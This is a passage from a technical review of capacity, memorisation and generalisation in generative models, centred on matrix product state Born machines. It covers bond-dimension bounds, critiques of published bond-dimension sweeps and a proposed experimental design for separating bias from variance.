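If $\beta=0.5$, the last threshold is at $n=4d$. Two models can then produce outputs with a similarity of 0.94 while neither has found the most important direction in the data, because one direction among $d$ hardly affects the comparison. Maillard and Goldt report the same separation between agreement and recovery of the main factors in convolutional denoisers and in the face data that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence of low variance but poor evidence that they have learned the structure that matters.

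### Why generalisation is not best at the threshold

In the ImageNet experiment, FID got worse just after copying stopped, when the samples were new but blurred. FID then improved all the way to 100,000 images, more than 100 times the critical size. Some of the low FID during copying is an artefact, since copies score well on it, but the blurring is real. In the solvable model, the point where FID worsened corresponds to $n=d$, where the covariance is nearly singular, which also causes the peak in linear regression.

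Pan and Kern (2026), in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, found a similar drop in quality with simulated maps of hydrogen gas in the universe. Larger networks needed more maps before they stopped copying, though Pan and Kern note that the fixed training length partly determines how many. With 1,024 maps, a mid-sized network no longer copied, but its maps lacked about a third of the large-scale structure and matched the real distribution of pixel values less well than the near-copies it made when trained on 64 maps. Both problems eased with 4,096 maps.

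Some of the poor samples may be false memories, which are images that a network generates repeatedly but that match nothing in the training set. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reports that, on several image datasets, these were most common at the boundary between copying and generalising. The boundary came at larger training sets for wider networks.

The threshold is only the point at which a model can no longer store its training examples. At that point it may still have far too few examples to estimate the distribution well, and the error from a limited sample keeps shrinking with more data.

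A model can also generalise well on the other side of the threshold, where it has plenty of room to memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime. This is a prediction task, but it clearly separates storage from learning. They estimated a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter from tests on random answers. At that capacity, storing the answers to all 6,328 training problems for the prime 113 would take about 55,000 parameters. Models somewhat larger than this still learned the rule without memorising the answers first. Only considerably larger models memorised first, starting at roughly the size where storing random answers became faster than learning the rule.

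## Bond dimension as a measure of capacity

Researchers have to measure how much a neural network can store by training it on random data. For a Born machine built from a matrix product state, they can calculate much of the answer from the bond dimension, a setting that limits how strongly the two parts of a divided string can depend on each other.

### From a chain of matrices to a probability

Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, trained such models on binary strings. For each position $k$ in a string of $N$ bits, the model has two matrices, one for a 0 and one for a 1. To evaluate a string $v$, one picks the matrix that matches each bit and multiplies them in order:

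$$\Psi(v)=A^{(1)v_1}A^{(2)v_2}\cdots A^{(N)v_N}.$$

The matrices at position $k$ have $D_{k-1}$ rows and $D_k$ columns, with $D_0=D_N=1$, so the product is a single number. $D_k$ is the bond dimension at cut $k$, the point between bits $k$ and $k+1$. Without a subscript, $D$ is the largest bond dimension allowed at any cut. The model has $2\sum_k D_{k-1}D_k$ parameters.

The product can be negative, so the model squares it and divides by the total:

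$$q(v)=\frac{\Psi(v)^2}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_v\Psi(v)^2.$$

The sum has $2^N$ terms, but the chain allows a shortcut. Start with $E_0=1$ and compute

$$E_k=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\big(A^{(k)b}\big)^{\top}E_{k-1}\,A^{(k)b}$$

for each position in turn. The last one, $E_N$, equals $Z$. The work grows in proportion to the length of the string instead of doubling with every bit. Training and test loss are therefore exact, and a similar calculation lets the model generate strings one bit at a time.

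Han and colleagues start from small random matrices and sweep back and forth along the chain. At each pair of neighbouring bits, the algorithm merges the two matrices into one block and adjusts it to lower the training loss. It then splits the block by singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple terms ordered by size. The algorithm drops the smallest terms and any beyond the maximum $D$, and the number of remaining terms becomes the new bond dimension at that cut. Bond dimensions can therefore grow where the data are strongly correlated and stay small elsewhere.

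### What the bond dimension limits

If we cut the string after bit $k$, we can write the values of $\Psi$ in a table with a row for each possible prefix and a column for each possible suffix. The left part of the chain turns a prefix into $D_k$ numbers, the right part does the same for a suffix, and $\Psi$ is the inner product of the two lists. The table therefore has rank at most $D_k$. Conversely, repeated singular value decompositions turn any table of values into a chain whose bond dimension at each cut equals the table's rank at that cut. The rank can't exceed the number of rows or columns, so a bond dimension above $2^{\min(k,N-k)}$ at cut $k$ adds no capacity. For 20-bit strings, this ceiling is 2 at the first and last cuts and 1,024 in the middle.

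Now scale $\Psi$ so that its squares sum to one, and let $\lambda_\alpha$ be the singular values of the table. Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning*, derive the bound

$$S=-\sum_\alpha\lambda_\alpha^2\ln\lambda_\alpha^2\le\ln D_k.$$

The bound on $S$ follows because at most $D_k$ singular values are non-zero, and entropy is largest when they are all equal. Physicists call $S$ the entanglement entropy.

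For data, the more useful quantity is the mutual information $I$, which measures how much a prefix reveals about its suffix. Harada, Okubo and Kawashima (2024), in *Tensor tree learns hidden relational structures in data to construct generative models*, give the chain $I\le S\le\ln D_k$. The bound $I\le\ln D_k$ also has a short direct proof. Write the decomposition as $\Psi(a,b)=\sum_\alpha u_{a\alpha}\lambda_\alpha w_{b\alpha}$, where $a$ is the prefix and $b$ the suffix. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $q(a,b)\le q(a)\,\|w_b\|^2$. Averaging over strings from the model then gives

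$$I=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(a,b)}{q(a)q(b)}\right]\le\ln\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{q(a,b)}{q(a)q(b)}\right]\le\ln\sum_b\|w_b\|^2\le\ln D_k.$$

A model with $D=100$ can thus carry at most 6.6 bits of information across any cut, however long the string. Squaring doesn't raise this limit, though it makes the model more flexible. *Plastic Tensor Networks for Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Akamatsu, Harada and colleagues, 2025) points out that the corresponding network for the probabilities has bond dimension $D^2$ but no extra free parameters. A general lemma in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws of Neural Quantum States* (2026) bounds mutual information by the logarithm of the rank of the probability table. Applied here, it would give a limit up to twice as high as the direct proof does.

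### Parity and stored strings

Consider the strings with an even number of 1s, all equally likely. Two matrices are enough for every position:

$$A^{0}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The model starts with the row $(1,0)$ and multiplies it by the matrix for each bit. Each 1 swaps the two entries and each 0 leaves them unchanged, so the row is $(1,0)$ after an even number of 1s and $(0,1)$ after an odd number. The final row's first entry is $\Psi$, which is 1 for even strings and 0 for odd ones. Parity therefore needs only $D=2$ at any length, and $D=1$ is too small because it makes the bits independent. *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States* (2019) finds the same rank of two, with one direction for even prefixes and one for odd. For 20 bits, a model with 152 parameters represents a uniform distribution over the 524,288 even strings.

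A bond dimension of $D=n$ is always enough to store $n$ arbitrary strings. The construction uses $n\times n$ diagonal matrices, where the $i$th diagonal entry of $A^{(k)b}$ is 1 if bit $k$ of string $i$ equals $b$, and 0 otherwise. The $i$th diagonal entry of the product is then 1 only when $v$ is string $i$. Multiplying the product by a row of $1/\sqrt n$ on the left and a column of ones on the right gives the empirical distribution. $D=n$ is also necessary at any cut where all the prefixes differ and all the suffixes differ, since the prefix then identifies the suffix and their mutual information is $\ln n$.

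Strings that share prefixes or suffixes can need a smaller bond dimension. Han and colleagues trained a model on Bars and Stripes, a set of 30 images of four by four pixels that contain full vertical bars or full horizontal stripes. They read each image row by row, and the trained model had a bond dimension of 15 at the halfway cut. The 14 bar patterns that aren't blank or filled each need their own channel, because the top half determines the bottom half. All the stripe images can share one channel, because their upper rows don't constrain the lower ones.

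For 100 random strings of 20 bits, the first six bond dimensions can be at most 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the last six have the same limits in reverse order. The seven in the middle can be as large as 100. At these limits, the formula gives 156,520 parameters to store 2,000 bits. Random strings usually share a few prefixes and suffixes, so the exact requirement is a little lower.

Many of these parameters are redundant. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbours in the chain changes both neighbours but leaves $\Psi$ the same. Physicists call this gauge freedom, and it reduces the number of independent parameters by $D_k^2$ at each cut. The overall scale of $\Psi$ is also redundant, which reduces the number by one more. The table gives both counts for 20-bit strings.

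| Maximum $D$ | Raw parameters | Without redundancy | Most information across a cut (bits) | Can represent exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 0 | independent bits |
| 2 | 152 | 75 | 1 | even parity |
| 8 | 1,960 | 959 | 3 | any 8 strings |
| 100 | 156,520 | 75,599 | 6.6 | any 100 strings |
| 1,024 | 2,796,200 | 1,048,575 | 10 | any distribution |

The same subtraction gives the parameter counts in the four-string example. With two bits, the $D=1$ model has four raw parameters but represents exactly the earlier two-parameter family, and the $D=2$ model has eight but represents exactly the three-parameter family.

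Suppose the training set consists of 100 random even-parity strings. The true distribution needs a bond dimension of $D=2$, while the training set needs $D$ close to 100. An incomplete sample can require a far larger bond dimension than the full population because the missing strings create accidental correlations between prefixes and suffixes. Bond dimension measures correlation across a cut, and the bond dimension a model needs is not determined by the number of strings or bits.

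The threshold for exact copying therefore need not be where the number of parameters matches the size of the data. Here the raw parameter count exceeds the 100 training examples at $D=2$ and the 2,000 training bits at $D=9$, but the model can't copy the training set exactly until $D$ is close to 100. Increasing $D$ further gives no new perfect fit, because the likelihood has only one maximiser.

### The random-pattern experiment

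Han and colleagues checked the storage limit on random 20-bit strings, averaging over ten training sets of each size. Their models reached the lowest possible training loss for $n$ different strings, $\ln n$ nats, whenever $n$ was no larger than the maximum bond dimension. With more strings, the loss gradually rose above $\ln n$. A Hopfield network, an older model of associative memory, instead fails abruptly when the number of patterns passes about 0.14 times the number of bits. In *Tree Tensor Networks for Generative Modeling*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that tree-shaped networks also missed $\ln n$ when their bond dimension $D$ was below $n$.

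The diagonal construction suggests why the change is gradual. With 101 strings and $D=100$, two strings can share a channel whose bits are random wherever the two strings differ. Two random 20-bit strings differ in about ten places, so each of the two becomes $2^9$ times less likely than it should be. Averaged over all 101 strings, this raises the loss by only 0.12 nats. The increase is larger for longer strings, because they differ in more places. This fits another finding by Han and colleagues, that the loss for 100 random strings rose linearly with string length at a fixed maximum $D$.

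These models use their parameters inefficiently. At $D=100$, exact storage comes to about 0.01 bits per raw parameter, compared with about 3.6 for GPT-style language models. The number of strings a chain can store grows in proportion to $D$, but its parameter count grows roughly as $D^2$.

### Order, images and training

The required bond dimension can depend heavily on the order of the bits. For example, in 20-bit strings whose second half repeats the first, the middle cut separates all ten bits from their copies, so a model that keeps this order needs $D=1{,}024$ and 2.8 million raw parameters. If each bit is placed next to its copy, the model can represent the same distribution with $D=2$ and 80 parameters.

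A poor order also makes training harder. Harada and colleagues trained on ten strings of 128 bits, with 32 random bits at each end and zeros in between. Training on a fixed chain stalled above the minimum loss of $\ln 10$, but reached it when the algorithm could rearrange the network into a tree that brought strongly correlated bits together. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that chains with $D=12$ failed to store ten long random strings. These chains had enough capacity, since the diagonal construction stores any ten strings with $D=10$, so the failure came from training.

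No ordering of an image's pixels along a chain keeps all neighbouring pixels close together. Reading the image row by row puts vertically adjacent pixels a full row apart, and a single bond has to carry all the correlation between the rows above and below. Convy and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a square patch and its surroundings in a collection of small photographs, and found that it grew with the length of the patch's boundary rather than its area. A grid-shaped network suits this pattern because it has a bond for every pixel along the boundary.

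For a chain, $\ln D$ has to grow with the width of the image. If each pixel along the boundary contributed 0.2 nats (an invented figure), an image 28 pixels wide would need $D$ of at least 270, and one twice as wide would need about 73,000. *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data* (2021) reports that the information grows roughly in proportion to the boundary in low-resolution images, but suggests that it may grow faster in more general ones.

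The signs of $\Psi$ are another source of redundancy, because squaring removes them. If all 20-bit strings are equally likely, $D=1$ is enough when every $\Psi$ is positive, but some sign patterns raise the rank at the middle cut to 1,024 without changing the distribution. Han and colleagues suspect that training can produce such unnecessary sign changes. A large bond dimension in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the learned distribution has strong correlations.

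Conversely, a model with a large nominal $D$ may behave like a much smaller one. Tang, Khoo and Ying (2025), in *Initialization and training of matrix product state probabilistic models*, generated 32,768 strings from a ring of 16 bits in which each bit depends on its two neighbours. A chain with $D=4$ can represent this distribution exactly. Starting from random matrices, ordinary gradient descent failed to learn the link between the first and last bits, even with $D=20$. The trained models closely resembled an open chain, which needs only $D=2$, and their loss stayed 0.33 nats too high. The two-site sweeps of Han and colleagues also got stuck.

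Tang and colleagues used natural gradient descent to fix the problem. It measures each step by how much it changes $\Psi$ rather than the matrices, so gauge freedom has no effect on training. Their result means that a flat curve of loss against $D$ can come from the training method even when larger models have more capacity.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Approximation Complexity of Matrix Product Operator (MPO) Born Machines*, study a related model for continuous data. They prove that it is NP-hard to approximate an arbitrary target distribution closely with a moderate bond dimension, so no efficient training method can always succeed unless P equals NP. They also prove that a moderate bond dimension is enough when the interactions are local and certain other conditions hold. Both results concern a target given by a formula, so they don't address error from a limited sample.

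### VC bounds for tensor networks

Khavari and Rabusseau (2021), in *Lower and Upper Bounds on the VC-Dimension of Tensor Network Models*, measure capacity by the VC dimension. Their models are linear, with a tensor network supplying the weights. The results cover classification, regression and completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a large table. For the last two tasks they use the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for numerical outputs. With $M$ parameters spread over $V$ tensors, they prove that

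$$\text{dimension}\le2M\log_2(12V).$$

The proof uses the fact that each output is a polynomial of degree at most $V$ in the parameters. A classical theorem limits how many sign combinations a set of such polynomials can take. For enough inputs, this limit is smaller than the number of possible labellings, so the class can't produce them all.

For a chain of $N$ binary variables, the upper bound grows as $ND^2\log N$. Khavari and Rabusseau also prove a lower bound of $2D^2$, provided $D$ is below a ceiling similar to the one above. The growth with $D^2$ is therefore right for a fixed length, but the growth with length is less certain. For binary chains, they confirm the growth with length, up to the logarithm, only when $D=2$ and $N$ is divisible by three. At $N=20$ and $D=8$, the dimension is between 128 and about 31,000. At $D=100$, the upper bound of 2.5 million is uninformative because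 it exceeds the number of 20-bit strings.

For classifiers with a loss between zero and one, the bound on the gap between training and test loss is of order $\sqrt{M\log n/n}$. With 20 binary variables, bond dimension $D=2$ and 95% confidence, the full formula gives a bound above one for 10,000 examples and 0.13 for a million.

These theorems don't cover a Born machine trained by likelihood, because its probabilities are not linear in the tensor. The polynomial argument still applies, because $q(v)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ exactly when $\Psi(v)^2-tZ$ is positive, and this expression is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the same parameters. The pseudo-dimension of the model's probabilities is therefore at most $2M\log_2(24N)$. However, this doesn't bound the gap as it does in the theorems, since that step requires a bounded loss and the NLL has no upper limit.

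## What bond-dimension sweeps show and cannot show

A single integer, the bond dimension $D$, limits the capacity of a matrix product state, so it seems easy to test the classical account by training the same model at several values of $D$ on the same data and plotting the test loss. Stokes and Terilla (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling with Matrix Product States*, did this for strings with an even number of 1s. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres (2024), in *Tensor Network Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, did something similar for a Born machine that proposes solutions to an optimisation problem. Strashko and Stoudenmire (2022), in *Generalization and Overfitting in Matrix Product State Machine Learning Architectures*, varied $D$ in supervised models, which predict an answer for each input and are not generative. The table also includes experiments by three groups already introduced.

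| Sweep | Task | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stokes and Terilla | Generative: even-parity strings | 10,486 | Best test loss at $D=3$ |
| Han and colleagues | Generative: handwritten digits | 1,000 | Training loss falls as $D$ grows; no test loss against $D$ |
| Gili and colleagues | Generative: strings with ten 1s | 1,848 | Of $D$ = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, lowest training loss at 5, best samples at 7 |
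| Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres | Generative: portfolios | Changes each round | From $D=2$ to 20, closest fit generally at 20, best portfolios at small $D$ |
| Tang and colleagues | Generative: ring of 16 bits | 32,768 | Loss stays too high up to $D=20$ |
| Strashko and Stoudenmire | Supervised: regression | 50 to 800 | Best $D$ rises with the number of examples |
| Strashko and Stoudenmire | Supervised: classifying digits | 1,024 | Accuracy improves with $D$; no peak in the error |

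### Strings with a known rule

Stokes and Terilla used three non-overlapping samples for training, validation and testing, each containing 2% of the 524,288 even-parity strings of 20 bits. As the bond dimension $D$ increased, the loss fell and then rose again, which they describe as the expected bias-variance trade-off. The best value was $D=3$, where training and test loss differed by 0.0237 bits. The true distribution has a loss of 19 bits and random guessing has a loss of 20. A model that exactly memorised the training set would have a training loss of 13.36 bits and an infinite test loss.

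Oddly, $D=2$ is enough to represent the source exactly. Part of the explanation may be that the training algorithm doesn't minimise the NLL. Instead, it represents the training set as a vector with the entry $1/\sqrt n$ at each of the $n$ training strings and zero elsewhere, then moves the model's vector as close to it as possible, one position in the chain at a time. Training stops early, based on the distance to a similar vector for the validation strings. This rule penalises copying, since a copy of the training set is at distance 1.41 from the validation vector, compared with 1.31 for the true distribution and 1.34 for independent fair bits.

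A rough calculation suggests that $D=2$ should also perform best under this objective. If the strings are cut in the middle, the training vector can be arranged as a table of prefixes and suffixes. Two of the table's singular values, both about 0.11, come from parity. The rest come from which strings happened to be sampled, and the largest is about 0.06. The best rank-2 approximation therefore keeps the parity pattern, and a third dimension mostly adds sampling noise. The optimum at $D=3$ probably reflects how easily the algorithm finds a good solution rather than how much capacity parity needs. It could also be chance, since Stokes and Terilla plot a single representative curve.

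Gili and colleagues used a different rule, under which a 20-bit string is valid if it has exactly ten 1s. They trained on 1% of the 184,756 valid strings for 100 passes, without early stopping. They ran each bond dimension 30 times and kept the run with the median training loss. They then measured the share of unseen generated strings that were valid, the share of all generated strings that were both unseen and valid, and the share of all unseen valid strings that were generated at least once. All three scores were highest at $D=7$, although the training loss there was only the third lowest of the five bond dimensions. The lowest was at $D=5$.

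They conclude that models with $D$ above 7 are too expressive to generalise well, but the training losses suggest that incomplete optimisation could explain the result instead. A chain with $D=11$ can represent everything that a chain with $D=5$ can, so at its optimum its training loss would be at least as low. The models with $D$ = 7, 9 and 11 all had higher losses than the $D=5$ model, so none of them had reached its optimum. At least one of the two largest also fitted the training set worse than the $D=7$ model did, whereas overfitting would have made it fit better.

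Representing the source exactly takes a larger bond dimension than the best model had. At the middle cut, the chain has to carry the number of 1s so far, which can be anything from 0 to 10, so it needs $D=11$. But extreme counts are rare. The seven counts from 2 to 8 cover 99.9% of valid strings, the five from 3 to 7 cover 97.7%, and the three from 4 to 6 cover only 82%. This explains why $D=3$ is too small and why there is little to gain beyond $D=7$, but it doesn't explain a decline.

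No model in the sweep came close to storing the training set exactly, either. In separate runs at $D=7$, the KL divergence from the training set to the model was 4.575 nats, only 0.03 nats lower than for the true distribution ($\ln 100$, or 4.605). About 1.1% of the best model's samples were training strings, compared with 1% expected from the true distribution. Storing all 1,848 strings exactly would probably require a bond dimension of several hundred.

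### Images and portfolios

Han and colleagues trained on 1,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and measured how the training loss changed with $D$. The loss fell as $D$ grew, towards its minimum of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which $D=1{,}000$ is always enough to reach. At $D=100$ the samples contained hooks and loops like those in real digits. In a run with $D$ capped at 800, the loss ended at 16.8 nats, many bonds had reached the cap, and many samples were still not recognisable as digits. A chain of this length with every bond at 800 has about a billion raw parameters, or a million per image, so by that count the model was overparameterised even though it had not stored its training set.

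The samples became clearer as the training loss fell. But a model that minimised this loss would generate only the training images, which are perfectly clear, so clearer samples are not evidence that a larger $D$ generalises better.

Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres could calculate how well each model fitted its source because they knew the distribution that the training data came from. Their Born machine is part of a routine that searches for low-risk portfolios. In each round, the routine draws training data from a pool of earlier solutions, favouring good ones, trains the model on them, and adds the model's new proposals to the pool. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres also trained a $D=20$ model on the same data in every round for comparison. Over 40 runs per setting, the $D=20$ model was generally the closest to the source, yet the routine tended to find better portfolios with small $D$. Earlier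 work had suggested overfitting as the reason for a similar result. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres argue that overfitting would have moved the larger models further from the source, which did not happen.

Their reply is correct for the divergence they measured, but a model can score well on it by copying. The source distribution covers only solutions already in the pool, so, as they point out, a model that matched it perfectly would never propose anything new. Small models may do better at the search because they copy less accurately. Randomly flipping about 1% of the bits in each proposal similarly worsened the divergence and improved the portfolios. The best $D$ therefore depends on whether one scores the fit to the source or the value of new samples.

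### Supervised sweeps

Strashko and Stoudenmire found a clear U-shaped curve with many repeated training sets, but for regression rather than generative modelling. Each input has six numbers, and the model expands each number $x$ into $(1,x,x^2)$. The prediction is a weighted sum of all $3^6=729$ products, with the weights given by a matrix product state. Representing an arbitrary set of weights takes a bond dimension of $D=27$ in the middle of the chain, and they generated the target values from a chain with that bond dimension, without noise.

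The result of ordinary training depended strongly on the starting point, so they solved for all 729 weights directly, with a very small ridge penalty, and compressed the solution to each smaller $D$. They repeated this on 100 training sets at each sample size. With too few examples to determine all the weights, test loss was lowest at a $D$ well below 27, and the best $D$ rose with the number of examples. With more than 729 examples, the fit was nearly perfect. Optimising the compressed solutions further, on 32 training sets of 300 examples, gave the same pattern.

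This agrees with the classical account, in which more data supports more capacity, but it is a poor test for double descent. The peak in linear regression comes mainly from noise in the answers, and the answers here have no noise. At $D=27$, the model is an ordinary linear regression with 729 weights, and its error disappears once there are enough examples to determine them.

The classification experiment does include label noise. With 1,024 images of digits, the model fitted every training label at $D=6$, and test accuracy kept improving as $D$ increased further. Strashko and Stoudenmire then gave 10% or 20% of the images random labels and trained for up to 2,000 passes with $D$ between 2 and 20. They still found no double descent. They caution that they may have missed a narrow peak between the values of $D$ they tested, because the parameter count grows with $D^2$ and increases by about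 44% from $D=5$ to $D=6$.

They suspect that chains overfit mainly when the data suit a chain, which images do not. Another of their results supports this. The U shape nearly vanished when they strengthened the terms that multiply many inputs together, so that a small chain could no longer fit the regression data well. The comparison with digits is weaker evidence because it changes the data, the loss and the type of answer at once.

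### The curve at full bond dimension

For a generative chain trained by likelihood, we can work out the test loss at large bond dimension $D$ without running the sweep. Above the storage threshold, a chain can copy its training set exactly, so the optimum at every $D$ is the empirical distribution, which gives zero probability to any string not in the training set. If the training set lacks even one possible string, the test loss of a fully trained, unregularised model is therefore infinite at every $D$ above the threshold.

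In the parity experiment, the largest useful bond dimension is $D=1{,}024$, and storing 10,486 random strings exactly probably requires a value close to that. Suppose training at this size stopped slightly short of the optimum, leaving a model that copies a training string 99% of the time and otherwise picks a 20-bit string uniformly at random. Its loss would be 13.37 bits on a training string and 26.6 bits on an unseen one, which is much worse than the 20 bits from guessing uniformly.

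The argument doesn't cover smaller bond dimensions. Test loss could fall again somewhere between $D=3$ and the storage threshold, and a sweep that ends at $D=11$ or $D=20$ gives no evidence either way. The argument also doesn't cover models with regularisation or early stopping.

The choice of measure also affects what a sweep appears to show. The share of generated strings with even parity is 50% at $D=1$ and 100% for the true distribution, but also 100% for a copy of the training set. If this share fell at medium $D$ and recovered at large $D$, the error curve would look like a second descent even though the samples had become copies of training strings.

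### Capacity or training?

At the optimum, training loss can't rise with the bond dimension $D$, because padding the matrices with zeros turns any chain into a larger one with the same distribution. A rise is therefore a sign that training has failed, as it probably did in Gili's larger models. Training can also fail without a rise, by stalling at nearly the same loss for every $D$, as it did for Tang and colleagues.

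Tang and colleagues give a simplified example of why gradient descent struggles with chains. Fix every matrix except for an adjustable factor $c_i$ in front of each, so that the model depends only on the product of the factors. A step in one factor then changes the product as if the learning rate were multiplied by

$$\Big(\prod_{k\ne i}c_k\Big)^2.$$

With 16 positions and the other 15 factors all equal to 0.5, this is about $10^{-9}$, so training makes almost no progress. If they all equal 2, it is about $10^9$, and training is likely to diverge. A good starting point can avoid the problem. When Tang and colleagues started from a rough estimate of the distribution, made by another method from only 128 samples, ordinary gradient descent reached the best loss.

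The stopping rule also affects the curve. Han and colleagues followed the test loss during training on digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, with the cap on $D$ fixed:

| Training images | Test loss (nats) during training |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Falls to 40.26, then climbs quickly |
| 10,000 | Falls to 33.65, then rises slowly to 34.18 |
| 60,000 | Still falling after 75 passes |

With 1,000 images, a sweep that used the lowest held-out loss from each run would look quite different from one that used the final loss. With early stopping, each point is the best result that a model of that size reached during training. Training for a fixed number of passes mixes the effect of a model's size with the effect of how fast it trains, as it does in diffusion models.

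The algorithm of Han and colleagues, which Gili and colleagues adapted, adjusts each bond during training, so the stated $D$ on the horizontal axis is only a cap and can be misleading. Gili and colleagues report that their $D=7$ model ended with 1,152 parameters out of a possible 1,864. Studies that sweep $D$ in this way should report the trained models' final bond dimensions as well as the cap.

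### Bias and variance need repeated training sets

A test loss from one training set gives only the combined error from bias and variance. In the Gaussian example, the models with 3 and 30 parameters had almost the same excess loss, 0.152 and 0.161 nats, but it was nearly all bias in the first model and nearly all variance in the second. Stokes and Terilla's curve has the shape that a bias-variance trade-off would produce, but they didn't measure bias or variance.

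Gili and colleagues repeated their experiment on ten training sets, but only at $D=7$. The share of unseen samples that were valid ranged from 0.971 to 0.987, so results at that setting are stable. Without similar repeats at $D=3$ and $D=11$, we can't tell whether variance grows with the bond dimension.

To separate bias from variance, one has to average the models trained on different training sets, because their test losses alone don't determine the two terms. Suppose half of all training sets lead to a model of a fair coin with a 0.3 probability of heads, and the other half to a model with 0.7. Every model has the same test loss, so the losses have no spread. But the normalised geometric mean of the models is a fair coin, so the bias is zero and the entire error, 0.087 nats, is variance. Strashko and Stoudenmire report the mean and spread of the test loss over their training sets, which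 shows that the U shape is reliable but not which term causes it.

### Neural quantum states and quantum circuits

Two related kinds of quantum model offer apparent evidence of a second descent or of harmless overparameterisation. One is the neural quantum state, in which a neural network replaces the chain of matrices and outputs the number $\Psi(v)$ for each string $v$. In *Double descent*, Moss, Orfi and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to reproduce the lowest-energy state of a row of 12 magnetic spins. The row has $2^{12}$, or 4,096, configurations. The networks learned from the exact values of $\Psi$ for the 75% of configurations where it was largest and were tested on the rest.

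Test loss fell until the network had about as many parameters as there were training configurations. It then rose to a peak at roughly 100,000 parameters, about 24 times the size of the state space, before falling again. A table of 4,096 numbers would store the entire state, so a network large enough to reach the second descent is useless as a compact description.

The parameter count at the first minimum roughly tracked the number of distinct training configurations. When Moss and colleagues drew 3,072 configurations at random according to their probabilities, only about 728 were distinct, and the minimum moved to about 728 parameters. The rule failed when they chose configurations uniformly, because the minimum then came at smaller networks.

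The second descent doesn't conflict with the argument about full bond dimension, because this training is regression. Training gives the network the correct value for each training configuration, but the loss doesn't constrain the network's other outputs or the total probability. Near the peak, the total probability was too large with one type of training set and too small with another.

The other model is the circuit Born machine, which produces its probabilities with a quantum circuit. In *Identifying overparameterization in Quantum Circuit Born Machines*, Delgado, Rios and Hamilton (2023) call such a circuit overparameterised when gradient descent reliably brings its loss close to zero. They simulated circuits of 2 to 8 qubits with 100 random starting points each, and found a critical depth beyond which training almost always succeeded. With 8 qubits, that depth was 40 layers (1,136 parameters)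 for data from simulated particle collisions and 85 layers (2,396 parameters) for a distribution over just two strings, all 0s and all 1s.

A matrix product state can represent that two-string distribution with $D=2$, so the critical depth measures how hard the circuit is to train rather than how complex the target is. Delgado and colleagues also fitted the circuits to the complete target distribution, with no held-out data. A perfect fit was therefore the correct outcome, and their result is not evidence about whether large models generalise.

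### A more informative sweep

Short strings from known sources would avoid most of these problems. There are only about a million strings of 20 bits, so a computer can list them all and calculate the test loss exactly. Training sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 strings would show whether the best $D$ moves with the amount of data, as it does in regression. The smallest set is especially useful because $D=100$ is enough to store it, so a sweep up to $D=128$ would pass the storage threshold with little computation.

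Each combination of sample size and bond dimension needs perhaps 20 independent training sets, with one model trained on each. The normalised geometric mean of the 20 models serves as the average model, and Heskes's formula then gives the bias and variance. Mixing 1% of the uniform distribution into every model would keep both finite, although it would slightly change the quantity being measured. With 20 models, the estimated bias is too high by about a twentieth of the variance, and a simple correction can remove most of this error.

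Parity and the ten-1s rule treat every position alike, so shuffling the bits doesn't change the $D$ they require. A test of order needs a different source, such as strings whose second half repeats the first, which require $D=2$ or $D=1{,}024$ depending on the order. Shuffling the positions changes how much correlation the chain has to carry across each cut, but not the information in the training set. If the best $D$ changes with the order, parameter count relative to sample size can't be what determines it.

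To expose training failures, the model at each $D$ should be trained from several random starting points and also from the finished model at the next smaller $D$, padded with zeros. Starting from the padded model guarantees that training loss begins no higher than it ended at the smaller $D$. When the chain is large enough to represent the source, another run can start from the true distribution. If that run ends with a lower training loss than the others, the others had not reached the optimum.

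Every run should continue until the training loss stops falling, with copies of the model saved along the way. Performance on a separate validation set can then determine which copy to use as the early-stopped model. This gives two curves against $D$, with and without early stopping, that differ only in training time.

Copying is easy to measure exactly in these models. The formula for excess reproduction that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues apply to fragments also works for whole strings, if $s$ is the total probability the model gives to its training strings and $f$ is the total probability the source gives to them. The result should appear alongside the total probability the model gives to valid strings outside the training set, because a model that produces random noise also has almost no excess copying.
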